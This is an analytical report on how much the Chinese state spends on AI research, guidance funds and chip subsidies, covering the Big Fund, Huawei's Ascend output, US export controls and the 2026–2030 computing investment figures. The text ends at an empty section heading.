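*China Leaving US Behind on Artificial Intelligence* (Pawlyk, 2018) compared Jamieson's figures with Pentagon spending. A year later, an opinion article in The Hill compared the $70 billion with the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon reportedly planned to spend on AI research in fiscal 2020. By then, MIT Technology Review reported, people in Washington were citing the $70 billion as a projection of Chinese government spending. Commentators were comparing a whole country's purchases with one American department's research.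 A fair comparison would have included AI spending by Google, Amazon, American banks and everyone else in the United States.

The American figure was also unclear. Pawlyk wrote that the Pentagon was spending "hundreds of millions" on AI, but also cited a research firm whose figures imply about $2.4 billion for fiscal 2017. Since even the Pentagon figures in Pawlyk's reporting differed several-fold, a single sentence in a speech was unlikely to give a reliable figure for China's spending.

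CNAS, another Washington think tank, also published a high estimate. Its February 2019 report, *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, put the Chinese government's undisclosed AI spending in the tens of billions of dollars.

### An estimate from the finance ministry's accounts

Acharya and Arnold, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, estimated how much the Chinese government spent on AI research and development in 2018. China's finance ministry publishes figures for government spending on science but has no separate line for AI. So they looked at programmes with published descriptions of individual projects, worked out what share of the money went to AI, and applied that share to the ministry's totals.

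For basic research, Acharya and Arnold used the National Natural Science Foundation, China's largest funder in that area. They searched for terms such as "machine learning" and found grants worth 3.1% of its funding. Under the foundation's own classification, AI received 1.2%, or 3.2% with automation included. They settled on a range of 1% to 3%.

Applied research spending was harder to estimate. The researchers examined 594 sub-projects of the National Key R&D Programs, through which the government invites bids for work on practical problems. Under a strict test, which required a mention of AI, intelligent systems or a specific AI method, 22 qualified. Under a generous test, which also accepted words such as "smart" and "robot", 85 did. The funding announcements gave no budgets for sub-projects, so the researchers assumed that each programme divided its money equally among them. This put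 AI's share of the money at 3% under the strict test and 13% under the generous one. They lowered the upper figure to 10% because many of the "smart" projects probably spent most of their money on hardware.

The military part involved the most guesswork. The ministry did not explain 308.8 billion yuan of science spending in its accounts. Acharya and Arnold assumed that all of it might be military, that about 60% of it paid for research, and that 1% to 10% of this research concerned AI.

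| Kind of research | Budget in 2018 (billion yuan) | Assumed AI share | AI research (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 64.9 | 1–3% | 0.65–2 |
| Applied and development | 371.8 | 3–10% | 11–37 |
| Military | up to 185, assumed | 1–10% | 1.8–19 |
| Total | | | 13.5–57.5 |

The total is between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion. Acharya and Arnold give it "very low certainty" and ask readers not to quote the separate lines, which they calculated only to find the order of magnitude.

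They were more confident that China was not spending tens of billions a year. The government's reported research budget for all fields was about $63 billion in 2018, so spending $70 billion on AI alone would have exceeded it. The government could have hidden some of its research, but officials were under pressure to show that research spending was rising, which gave them a reason to exaggerate it. The United States planned to spend about $1 billion on civilian AI research and about $4 billion at the Pentagon in fiscal 2020, so the two governments were probably spending amounts of the same order of magnitude.

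The estimate is also old. The foundation's AI grants roughly doubled between 2014 and 2018. If all government AI research had kept growing at that pace, the range for 2025 would be about $7 billion to $28 billion. Nobody knows whether it did, so the 2018 figures cannot show that China spends only a few billion dollars today.

### What guidance funds raised and invested

The table excludes guidance funds because they buy shares in companies, which can spend the money on advertising or rent rather than research. Commentators often cited these funds as proof that China was far ahead, so Acharya and Arnold separately estimated how much of the funds' money went to AI.

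One estimate of how much guidance funds invested in AI in 2018 starts with 48 funds that seemed likely to invest in AI or other advanced technology, and that together hoped to raise $628 billion. Guidance funds as a whole had raised no more than a third of their targets by late 2018, which would leave the 48 with at most $209 billion. China's national chip fund had been investing about a fifth of its capital a year, and at that rate the 48 funds would have invested about $40 billion in 2018. If between 5% and 20% of this went to AI, companies in the field would have received $2 billion to $8 billion, or about 0.3% to 1.3% of the funds' $628 billion target.

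Acharya and Arnold chose generous assumptions and suspected that the true amount was lower. Most guidance funds are meant to invest over as long as ten years, more slowly than the chip fund. Data on venture capital, the money investors put into young companies in return for shares, provide another check. Investors of every kind put about $6 billion into Chinese AI firms in 2018, according to Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*. State-backed funds must have invested less than that, unless they put a lot of money into deals that the commercial databases missed.

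Some of the fundraising targets were never plausible. Hubei province wanted one fund to attract 1 trillion yuan, about a third of the province's yearly economic output. Shanghai's AI fund opened in August 2019 with a tenth of the $15 billion it sought. Many funds preferred to put the money they did raise into established companies and industrial parks, which were safer than start-ups. The state gives up part of its profit to attract private partners and bears most of the losses, but a manager who backs a risky start-up gains little if it succeeds.

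Fundraising has since become harder. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, said China's venture capital market was "dry" by September 2025. It expected the shortage of capital to keep China from transforming its economy with AI as fully as its leaders hoped. In such a market, a government can announce a large guidance fund and still have little to invest.

### A stricter count

Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that does research for the US government, were more sceptical. In *A Tentative Framework for Examining U.S. and Chinese Expenditures*, Colvin, Babou and colleagues (2019) suspected that Chinese announcements were too vague to compare with American budgets. They proposed comparing a Chinese sum with US federal spending on AI research only if the money came from the central government, was likely to be spent, went mainly to AI and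 paid for research.

In May 2018 Tianjin announced an AI fund of 100 billion yuan, or about $15 billion, which American journalists compared with Washington's yearly spending on AI research. The two figures were not comparable. The 100 billion yuan was a fundraising goal, to be met by the city and its investment partners over an unstated number of years, and the money would buy shares in companies. The fund's focus on AI was also doubtful, since it concentrated on robotics and reserved 30% of its capital for smart manufacturing and the modernisation of older industries.

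In their 2020 study, Colvin and colleagues applied the four conditions to 2018 spending and found $138 million that was at least partly comparable with American figures. Of this, $32 million came from the science foundation and $24 million from the key programmes. The other $82 million was their estimate of the AI portion of an 870 million yuan "megaproject" that shares the 2017 plan's name. The megaproject's whole budget was less than a thousandth of the plan's 2030 output target.

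IDA's figure is a minimum because it counts only the projects IDA could identify. CSET tried to estimate the total by assuming that the rest of the government's research budget resembled its samples, then adding an allowance for the military. This difference explains most of the gap between the two figures. For the three programmes that IDA compared directly, CSET's method gives $211 million to $452 million, only one and a half to three times IDA's amount.

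Much of the remaining difference comes from the definition of AI. CSET relied on a keyword search. IDA's researchers also searched by keyword, but they then read the project descriptions and counted a project only if AI was its main subject, following the rules that American agencies use for their own budgets. Only 11 of the 61 key-programme projects they found met that test. They put AI's share of the key programmes at 0.7%, while CSET had assumed 3% to 10%. If CSET had used 0.7% for applied research and 1% for basic research, its civilian total would have fallen to about 3.3 billion yuan, or less than $500 million.

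Colvin and colleagues would object to that calculation too, because the two programmes with good data covered only about 10% of the government's civilian research, and both teams had picked programmes where they expected to find AI. Colvin and colleagues concluded that nobody could credibly estimate the national total. They are right to be cautious about any exact figure, but this does not weaken CSET's case against estimates in the tens of billions, since a narrower definition of AI makes the total even smaller.

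### Military research

Neither study helps much in estimating China's military spending on AI, which worried American officials most. IDA excluded military research. CSET had no evidence that the PLA devoted a larger or smaller share of its research to AI than civilian agencies did, so it used similar shares for both. If the PLA's true share had been 30% instead of at most 10%, the upper end of CSET's total would have risen from $8.4 billion to nearly $14 billion. That total would still be far below $70 billion, but most of it would be military.

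This gap offers little reassurance. MIT Technology Review reported that most of China's AI money seemed to go to non-military research, and later corrected its article to be more cautious about the military figures. That impression came from a method that used data on civilian grants and guesses for everything else.

The studies also covered research rather than purchases. If the PLA bought a thousand finished drones with AI software, neither estimate would include the cost. Researchers have since turned to the PLA's published contracts for a more direct view of its purchases. Both estimates also leave out tax breaks, cheap loans and the research budgets of state-owned companies.

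### How Washington used the plan

The 2017 plan quickly became a standard reference in American debates. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), a briefing for members of Congress, begins its account of foreign interest in AI with the plan's release. American technology companies and defence contractors also invoked it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that American fears of losing such a race date from 2017. It cites a sponsored article in The Atlantic where the contractor Booz Allen and a think tank described the United States as "at the precipice of another defining moment in history".

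Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it. In its final report of March 2021, the commission warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. It asked Congress to double civilian AI research funding every year, from $2 billion in fiscal 2022 to $32 billion in fiscal 2026. It also recommended that the Pentagon spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research by 2025.

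Congress did not follow that schedule. The commission's plan called for $8 billion of civilian AI research by fiscal 2024, but actual funding was still in the low single-digit billions. In May 2024 four senators led by Chuck Schumer again proposed $32 billion a year, according to Blaze Media's *Schumer leads bipartisan group in a push to invest $32 billion*. Hagstrom's *Senators unveil bipartisan push to spend billions on AI research* quotes one of them, Mike Rounds, as arguing that China "now spends probably about 10 times more than we do on AI development". Congress did not provide the money that time either.

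Rounds may have been right that China was spending more than the United States, if not about how much more. The senators wanted money for non-military research, and CSET's estimate of China's civilian spending in 2018 was about two to six times the $1 billion that Washington planned for fiscal 2020. But the upper end of that range depends on the generous keyword count, and the ratio for total government research, including military research, was much closer to one.

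In April 2021 senators held a hearing on the Endless Frontier Act, which would have authorised $100 billion over five years for research into AI, quantum computing and other technologies. Conservative Daily News' *Democrats And GOP Aim To Counter Chinese Dominance In AI, Computing* (2021) presented the bill as an answer to Chinese competition. Much of it became part of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which authorised about $81 billion for the National Science Foundation over five years. Congress then appropriated much less than it had authorised. For fiscal 2024, it provided about $9.1 billion of the $15.6 billion authorised. Treating the $100 billion as American state spending would be much the same mistake as Americans made when they misread the $150 billion in China's plan.

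Semiconductors were the exception. The commission had recommended subsidies for American chip factories, and the 2022 act actually appropriated $52.7 billion for the industry. But Congress had other reasons to pay, including a worldwide chip shortage and American dependence on factories in Taiwan. Alarm over China's AI plan helped win support for new programmes in Washington, as alarm over Japan had done in 1983, but it produced much less money for AI research than the people who invoked it had asked for.

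### Did China reach its 2025 target?

According to China's industry ministry, the core AI industry's output exceeded 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. That is three times the 400 billion yuan target for that year, and more than the State Council had hoped for by 2030.

The comparison is fair only if officials counted the same products in both years. In 2018 Ding described the line between core and related industries as "fuzzy". An earlier government plan had counted chips, basic software and computer vision as core AI, but not smart vehicles, wearable devices or robots. If the 1.2 trillion yuan includes some of these non-core products, it should be compared with a target between the 400 billion yuan for core AI and the 5 trillion for related industries, and China may have missed that target.

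The speed of growth is another reason for caution. Market researchers estimated the industry at 15 billion yuan in 2017, so it would have had to grow eightyfold in eight years, or about 73% a year. Chatbots and other generative AI, which hardly existed as products in 2017, could explain part of that growth, as could a broader definition of the industry or a low starting estimate.

Local figures suggest that definitions vary. In January 2026 the city of Beijing announced a goal of expanding its core AI industry to more than 1 trillion yuan within two years, according to Xinhua's *Beijing targets trillion-yuan AI industry within two years under new action plan* (2026). That is almost as much as the ministry had just reported for the whole country. Foreign journalists often write "Beijing" when they mean the Chinese government, and APP's *China targets $142.5 billion AI industry within 02 years*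 presented the city's goal as China's, although the country had already passed it by the ministry's count.

Even a real rise in sales would not show that China will lead the world in AI by 2030. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) compared funding, talent, computing capacity and model quality, and judged China unlikely to overtake the United States by then and stay ahead. Private spending is a large part of the gap. Chan told a House committee in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion between them that year, while Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese AI companies, planned to invest just over $53 billion across three years.

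## China's state fund for computer chips, 2014 to 2026

Most Chinese guidance funds have raised far less than they announced. The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, is an exception. Its first phase aimed for 120 billion yuan and raised 138.7 billion, and two larger phases followed. After twelve years of investment by the fund, China is a large producer of ordinary chips. But the research group Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei, the country's leading maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as its American competitor Nvidia.

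### Three rounds of money

In June 2014 the State Council called chips a strategic industry that supports both the economy and national security. China was then spending more on imported chips than on imported oil. The government set up the fund three months later.

| Phase | Set up | Capital | Main backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | September 2014 | 138.7 billion yuan (about $22 billion) | Finance ministry, China Development Bank, China Tobacco |
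| II | October 2019 | 204.2 billion yuan (about $29 billion) | Finance ministry, China Development Bank, local state companies |
| III | May 2024 | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) | Finance ministry, China Development Bank, large state banks |

The third phase is about as large as the first two together. It has 19 shareholders, including the finance ministry with 17.4% and the investment arm of China Development Bank with 10.5%, according to TechNode's *China's Big Fund registers new chip company with $47.5 billion capital* (2024). The ministry's share comes to 60 billion yuan. The shareholders have promised the capital but do not pay it all at once. The state banks told their investors they would pay their part within ten years.

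The fund buys minority stakes in companies, directly or through smaller funds, and later sells them to recover the money. If a new factory costs 10 billion yuan, the fund might put in 2 billion, a city's investment company 3 billion and the chipmaker 1 billion, and state banks might lend the other 4 billion. Adding up separate announcements by the fund, the city and the factory would give 15 billion, 50% too much, because the factory's 10 billion already includes the other two amounts.

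About two-thirds of the first phase's money went to chip factories and only about 6% to equipment and materials makers. That left the factories dependent on foreign machines, which the United States and its allies later restricted. Equipment is a main focus of the third phase, according to Tom's Hardware's *China pours more money into Big Fund III*. However, the Chinese broker CITIC Securities expected factories to keep the largest share.

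The Big Fund's three phases total just under $100 billion. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, invested about $41 billion in 2025 alone. The fund is therefore small for its task, but the state also supports chipmakers with tax breaks, cheap loans and local government money.

### The 70% target

In May 2015 the government published Made in China 2025, a plan to move Chinese industry into more advanced products. It called for Chinese suppliers to provide 40% of core components and materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025, and analysts usually apply these targets to chips.

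China missed the first target by a wide margin. The market research firm IC Insights calculated that factories in China made 15.9% of the chips the country bought in 2020, measured by value. That figure includes factories owned by foreign firms such as Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese-owned companies made only about 6%. By 2023 the share made in China, including by foreign firms, had risen to about 23%, so it would have had to roughly triple in two years to reach 70%.

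The domestic share is much higher for AI chips, but it is a poor measure of success because it also rises when foreign supply falls. Suppose a country buys 100 AI chips a year and makes 10 of them itself. If foreign supply falls to 10 and domestic output doubles to 20, the domestic share rises from 10% to 67%, but the country gets only 30 chips a year. Something like this has happened in China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, said the company's Chinese market share had "dropped to zero", according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Chinese AI companies still cannot get all the chips they want.

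### How advanced the factories are

Chipmakers label each generation of their manufacturing process with a figure in nanometres. A smaller figure generally means that more circuits fit in the same area and each calculation uses less power, though the figure no longer measures any particular part of the chip.

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker and one of the Big Fund's main investments, has kept advancing but has stayed about five years behind TSMC. TSMC began mass production at 7 nanometres in 2018, and SMIC was making a 7-nanometre processor for a Huawei phone by 2023. TSMC reached 5 nanometres in 2020. In December 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a newer Huawei phone and found a chip made with SMIC's next process. TechInsights placed that process in the 5-nanometre class, though it packs circuits less densely than TSMC's.

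Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest chip patterns. SMIC ordered one in 2018, but the Dutch government, under American pressure, never let ASML deliver it. SMIC therefore has to print fine patterns with older machines, in several passes over the same layer. Each pass takes time and can introduce defects.

The result is a lower yield, meaning that a smaller share of the chips work. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC's 7-nanometre process produces substantially fewer working chips per wafer than TSMC's equivalent. It also cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, Huawei's AI chip, while TSMC takes around three months for similar chips.

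Huawei sells many of its imperfect chips. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that only a fraction of the processors and memory for Huawei's Ascend 950 meet the full specification. Huawei sorts these parts by quality and pairs weaker processors with weaker memory, so two chips sold under the same name can differ in performance.

### Huawei's output

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and projected 805,000 for 2025, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Many of these chips used dies, the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits, made by the Taiwanese company TSMC. Huawei had got around export controls to stockpile more than 2.9 million of these Ascend dies, and each of its 910C chips uses two. The output of those two years therefore can't all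 be credited to the Big Fund.

Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025, and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. SMIC probably has the capacity to make them, since SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, of which Ascend would need at most 20,000.

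The chips are now good enough for commercial use. On 1 December 2026 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Over two hours, users typically waited 277 milliseconds for an answer to start and then received about 138 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). These are DeepSeek's own figures, and they benefit from caching, which let the system reuse earlier calculations for most of the text it received.

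In DeepSeek's comparison with a competing chip, one version of Huawei's Ascend 950 produced text at 94% of the competitor's speed when there were few users. Its total capacity was 33% of the competitor's for reading requests and 42% for writing answers, according to CFi.CN's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026). A company would need two to three Huawei chips to do the work of one competing chip, along with the electricity and buildings to run them.

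Running a model to answer users is also easier than training a new one, which may require thousands of chips to work together for weeks. Shan and Patel point out that Huawei has no leading AI laboratory of its own to prove that its chips can handle training, while DeepSeek cannot buy the computing power it needs. Each therefore has a strong reason to help the other. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027.

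### The memory shortage

An AI chip needs memory that can supply data as fast as the chip can process it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) does this with stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States sell nearly all HBM.

Epoch AI judges that HBM, rather than processors, currently limits Huawei's output. Its 4% estimate assumes that Huawei uses stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM as well as slower substitutes. With Chinese-made HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

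CXMT, China's largest memory maker, began producing small quantities of an advanced type of memory called HBM3E in 2026, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Reuters' sources put CXMT's yield, the share of its HBM3E chips that work, at 20% to 30%, against about 70% at SK Hynix (relayed by Popa, 2026, in *CXMT to start AI memory production*). At those yields, CXMT has to start between 2.3 and 3.5 times as many chips as SK Hynix to get the same number that work. One source said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation.

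In late October CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months. A month later no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei was selling chips with HBM under its own brand but did not name the manufacturer. Popa also reports that Huawei and three other Chinese companies raised the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50% in September as memory became more expensive.

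### Failed factories and corruption

The best-known failure is Wuhan Hongxin, a chip company founded in 2017 with a promised investment of 128 billion yuan, almost as much as the first phase of the Big Fund. Its founders had no record in chipmaking, but they persuaded a former head of research at TSMC to run it and planned to make chips at 14 and then 7 nanometres. By the end of 2019 the project had spent about 15 billion yuan. It bought an advanced ASML lithography machine, held a ceremony for its arrival and soon used it as collateral for a bank loan. In 2020 the district government admitted that the project had run out of money and took it over, and in early 2021 the company dismissed its staff, having never sold a chip.

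Wuhan Hongxin relied on a local government that wanted a chip industry but could not judge the people offering to build one. The Big Fund had not invested in the project. The fund's managers knew the industry far better, but several came under investigation for corruption. In July 2022 the Communist Party's anti-corruption agency announced inquiries into Ding Wenwu, the head of the Big Fund, and Lu Jun, the former head of the company that managed its investments. In August it named three more people from that company.

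Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip conglomerate that the Big Fund had backed, failed to repay a bond in November 2020 and went through bankruptcy restructuring. In 2025 a court gave its former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, a suspended death sentence for embezzlement and other crimes. Yet the group had also used state money to build YMTC, now China's leading maker of flash memory, which stores data in phones.

No public accounts show how much the Big Fund lost through fraud or poor choices. The government evidently thought the losses were bearable, since it set up the fund's largest phase less than two years after the arrests. Fortune (2024) suggested that it did so because some Chinese chipmakers had succeeded and the United States was trying harder to hold the industry back.

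### How Washington replied

American officials at first treated Chinese chip subsidies mainly as unfair competition. In January 2017 President Obama's science advisers warned that the subsidies were distorting the market and could put American security at risk. In June 2018 the Trump administration announced tariffs aimed largely at products targeted by the Made in China 2025 plan. Chinese officials then used the plan's name less often, but the government kept funding the same industries.

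Security soon became the main argument. The United States restricted sales to Huawei in 2019 and stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips in 2020. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for advanced chip factories. BIS said the PLA could use such chips to design weapons and plan operations. It restricted sales to the whole country rather than to a list of military buyers because shops, banks and armies use the same chips.

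| Date | American decision | Response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the most powerful AI chips and for advanced factory equipment | Nvidia sells China versions with slower connections between chips |
| October 2023 | Controls cover those versions too | Nvidia designs a weaker chip, the H20 |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory | Chinese firms use stockpiles and unofficial channels |
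| April 2025 | Licences for the H20, which Washington agrees to grant in July | Beijing discourages companies from buying it |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | Beijing restricts imports |
| November 2026 | Controls on remote use of chips abroad | Too early to tell |

The United States also reversed some of its export controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

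### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 was a generation behind Nvidia's best chips but better than anything Huawei made. BIS's default had been to refuse such licences. In January 2026 it began to judge each application separately, with security conditions, a change that its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) presented as a way "to strengthen national security". The chips would pass through the United States on their way to China so that the US government could collect a 25% tariff.

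Supporters and opponents of selling American chips to China both assumed that China would buy them. Supporters argued that Chinese developers who could buy the chips would keep writing software for them, and that Huawei would lose customers. Opponents replied that the United States would be selling its main rival the computing power it lacked.

Beijing let in very few of Nvidia's H200 chips. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had already said that China was "rejecting" them (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). In July 2026 an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Beijing allowed limited deliveries in August. American licences reportedly allowed each buyer up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside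 the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200 chips and related products to China in the quarter ending 25 October. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that shipments had stopped but did not explain why. By then several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

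The same week, BIS also restricted Chinese companies' access to American chips through data centres in other countries. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from these data centres, which the earlier controls on shipments did not clearly forbid. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese-owned companies with more computing power than about 760 H200s. BIS measures this by multiplying a chip's speed by the precision of its calculations.

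### Did the controls slow China or help it?

Supporters of the controls point out that SMIC has no extreme-ultraviolet machines and that Huawei can no longer use TSMC openly or buy HBM freely from South Korea. Chinese AI companies have also gone to some trouble to use American chips. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia chips that the United States bans from export to China. If that is right, Chinese developers still prefer American chips for their hardest work.

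It is harder to know where China would be without the controls. SMIC was already years behind TSMC in 2018, and the Korean memory makers had worked on HBM for more than a decade, so Chinese companies would probably have trailed in both areas anyway. But the controls clearly affected the supply of HBM, because Chinese chipmakers had bought it from Samsung and then had to find other sources.

Critics of US export controls argue that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers. The Big Fund could pay for factories, but it could not make demanding customers spend years fixing the problems of a weaker product. Before 2022, companies such as Alibaba and Tencent had little reason to choose a slower Chinese chip with unfamiliar software. Now Huawei expects $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, and its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, says its chips outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews'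 *Глава Huawei* (2026). DeepSeek's engineers have also adapted their software to Huawei's chips and published the code, which makes it easier for other companies to switch.

The claim that the controls of October 2022 led China to fund its chipmakers is weaker, because the government had set up the Big Fund eight years earlier and its second phase three years earlier. Previous American measures may have encouraged the second phase, since it came five months after the restrictions on Huawei. The 2022 controls may likewise have made the third phase larger, but Beijing had wanted its own chip industry long before them.

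The H200 episode complicates both accounts. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong equalled the number of 910Cs Huawei planned to make in all of 2026, and the H200 is the better chip. Much of China's shortage that year was therefore Beijing's choice. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than rely on better ones from Nvidia. Beijing's refusal of the H200s suggests that selling more American chips would not have ended China's drive for independence, at least by 2026.

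The controls reduced the computing power that Chinese companies could buy after 2022, but they also gave Huawei customers who may help it improve its later chips. If Epoch AI's forecast is right, Huawei will still be three to four years behind Nvidia in 2030, so China would benefit mostly in the 2030s. The gap could be smaller if CXMT improves its yields quickly.

### What money could and could not speed up

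CXMT offers the clearest comparison because it makes both an easier product and a harder one. It was founded in 2016 with local state money, and the Big Fund later invested in it. By the second quarter of 2026 it earned 10% of the world's revenue from DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, and was the fourth-largest producer. In ten years, state money helped create a serious competitor in a market that three companies had dominated. CXMT could buy much of its equipment abroad, and it could sell ordinary memory to many customers while it learned.

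HBM uses the same basic chips, but its makers must also thin them, stack them and connect them with thousands of tiny vertical wires. CXMT had plenty of money and eager buyers for its HBM in 2026, but most of what it made still failed. Engineers raise yields by making a batch, finding the faults and changing the process. More money lets them run more batches at once, but they still have to wait for each one. Huawei takes eight months to get from wafer to finished chip, so it can see the final results of three successive changes in two years, while a company using TSMC can see eight.

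Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China made a similar point in DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). She described advanced chipmaking as "an engineering problem" and thought the state could do little more to speed up the research. In her view, that is why the new plan focuses so heavily on getting more out of the chips China already has.

At an event in September 2026, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). It also admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand.

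## China's computing build-out for 2026 to 2030

In March 2026 China adopted its fifteenth five-year plan, the government's main planning document for 2026 to 2030. The plan mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the previous one, according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, in DigiChina's forum on the plan. Between March and September, Chinese officials and unnamed sources gave five different sums for AI and computing over the plan period, ranging from 2 trillion to more than 10 trillion yuan. None of these sums is an AI budget approved by the legislature.

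### Five sums in yuan

The largest sum is an output target for AI-related industries. Zheng Shanjie, the head of China's planning commission (the National Development and Reform Commission), said on 6 March that these industries would be worth more than 10 trillion yuan ($1.45 trillion) by the end of 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's AI-related industries to top 10t yuan by 2030* (2026). The State Council named the same figure for related industries in its 2017 plan.

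In June, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg News that China was preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of data centres (*China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout*, 2026). State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the centres. Including work on the power grid, the total could reach at least 5 trillion yuan. Bloomberg reported that discussions of the draft plan were at an early stage and the details could change.

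On 31 July, the planning commission's spokesperson, Jiang Yi, said that the computing network would bring 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment by 2030. Jiang attributed the estimate to unnamed "relevant institutions" and added that companies do most of the investing in computing, according to the Securities Times' *4万亿元，算力网建设，迎来明确信号* (2026). Xinhua's English report, *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026), leaves out the attribution, so the estimate looked to foreign readers like the commission's own forecast.

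On 7 September the industry ministry published its plan for the information and communications sector, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026). The plan projects 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure over the five years to 2030.

| Date in 2026 | Who gave the figure | Yuan | Kind of figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Planning commission | Over 10 trillion | Output target for 2030 | AI-related industries |
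| 9 June | Bloomberg's unnamed sources | About 2 trillion | Draft spending plan for five years | Linked data centres, mostly run by state companies |
| 9 June | The same sources | At least 5 trillion | Draft investment projection | Those data centres plus work on the power grid |
| 31 July | Planning commission, citing other institutions | 4 trillion | Investment projection | The computing network |
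| 7 September | Industry ministry | 3.8 trillion | Investment projection | 5G, broadband, data centres and other information infrastructure |

The five rows add up to 24.8 trillion yuan, but this total counts much of the money several times. A data centre that China Mobile builds for the network would probably appear in each of the last four rows, and the fees its customers pay could count towards the first row.

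The ministry's projected total is smaller than the planning commission's, although it should be larger because information infrastructure includes phone masts, cables and satellites as well as data centres. One likely reason is that the ministry counts only telecom carriers and the larger internet companies. Its total would therefore exclude computing centres owned by cities or chipmakers, which the commission's unnamed institutions may have included.

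Spending on the power grid is also easy to confuse with spending on computing. People's Daily (2026) reported in June that the planning commission expects over 5 trillion yuan of grid investment by 2030, separate from computing. Bloomberg's 5 trillion includes the data centres, so its sources must have counted only part of the grid. State Grid, a state-owned company, plans to invest up to 4 trillion yuan over the same years, according to the IEA's *15th Five-Year Plan for Power Grid Development*. That sum is separate from the 4 trillion for computing. Most of the grid money would serve homes, factories and electric cars.

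Of these figures, 4 trillion yuan is the best guide to total Chinese investment in computing, and 2 trillion is a rough guide to the part that the state might arrange. The 3.8 trillion that the ministry expects is less than 3% above the 3.7 trillion that carriers and internet companies invested in the five years to 2025.

Reports convert the ministry's 3.8 trillion yuan figure into different dollar amounts because they use different exchange rates. *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030*, a China Daily text on the Hangzhou government's website, gives $566 billion, at about 6.71 yuan to the dollar. Other reports gave $532 billion, which implies an older rate of about 7.14. The rate in Xinhua's *China releases 5-year development plan for information, communications sector* (2026) would make it about $560 billion. The $34 billion gap between the highest and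 lowest figures is more than half a year's spending under the plan that Bloomberg described.

### Compared with American companies

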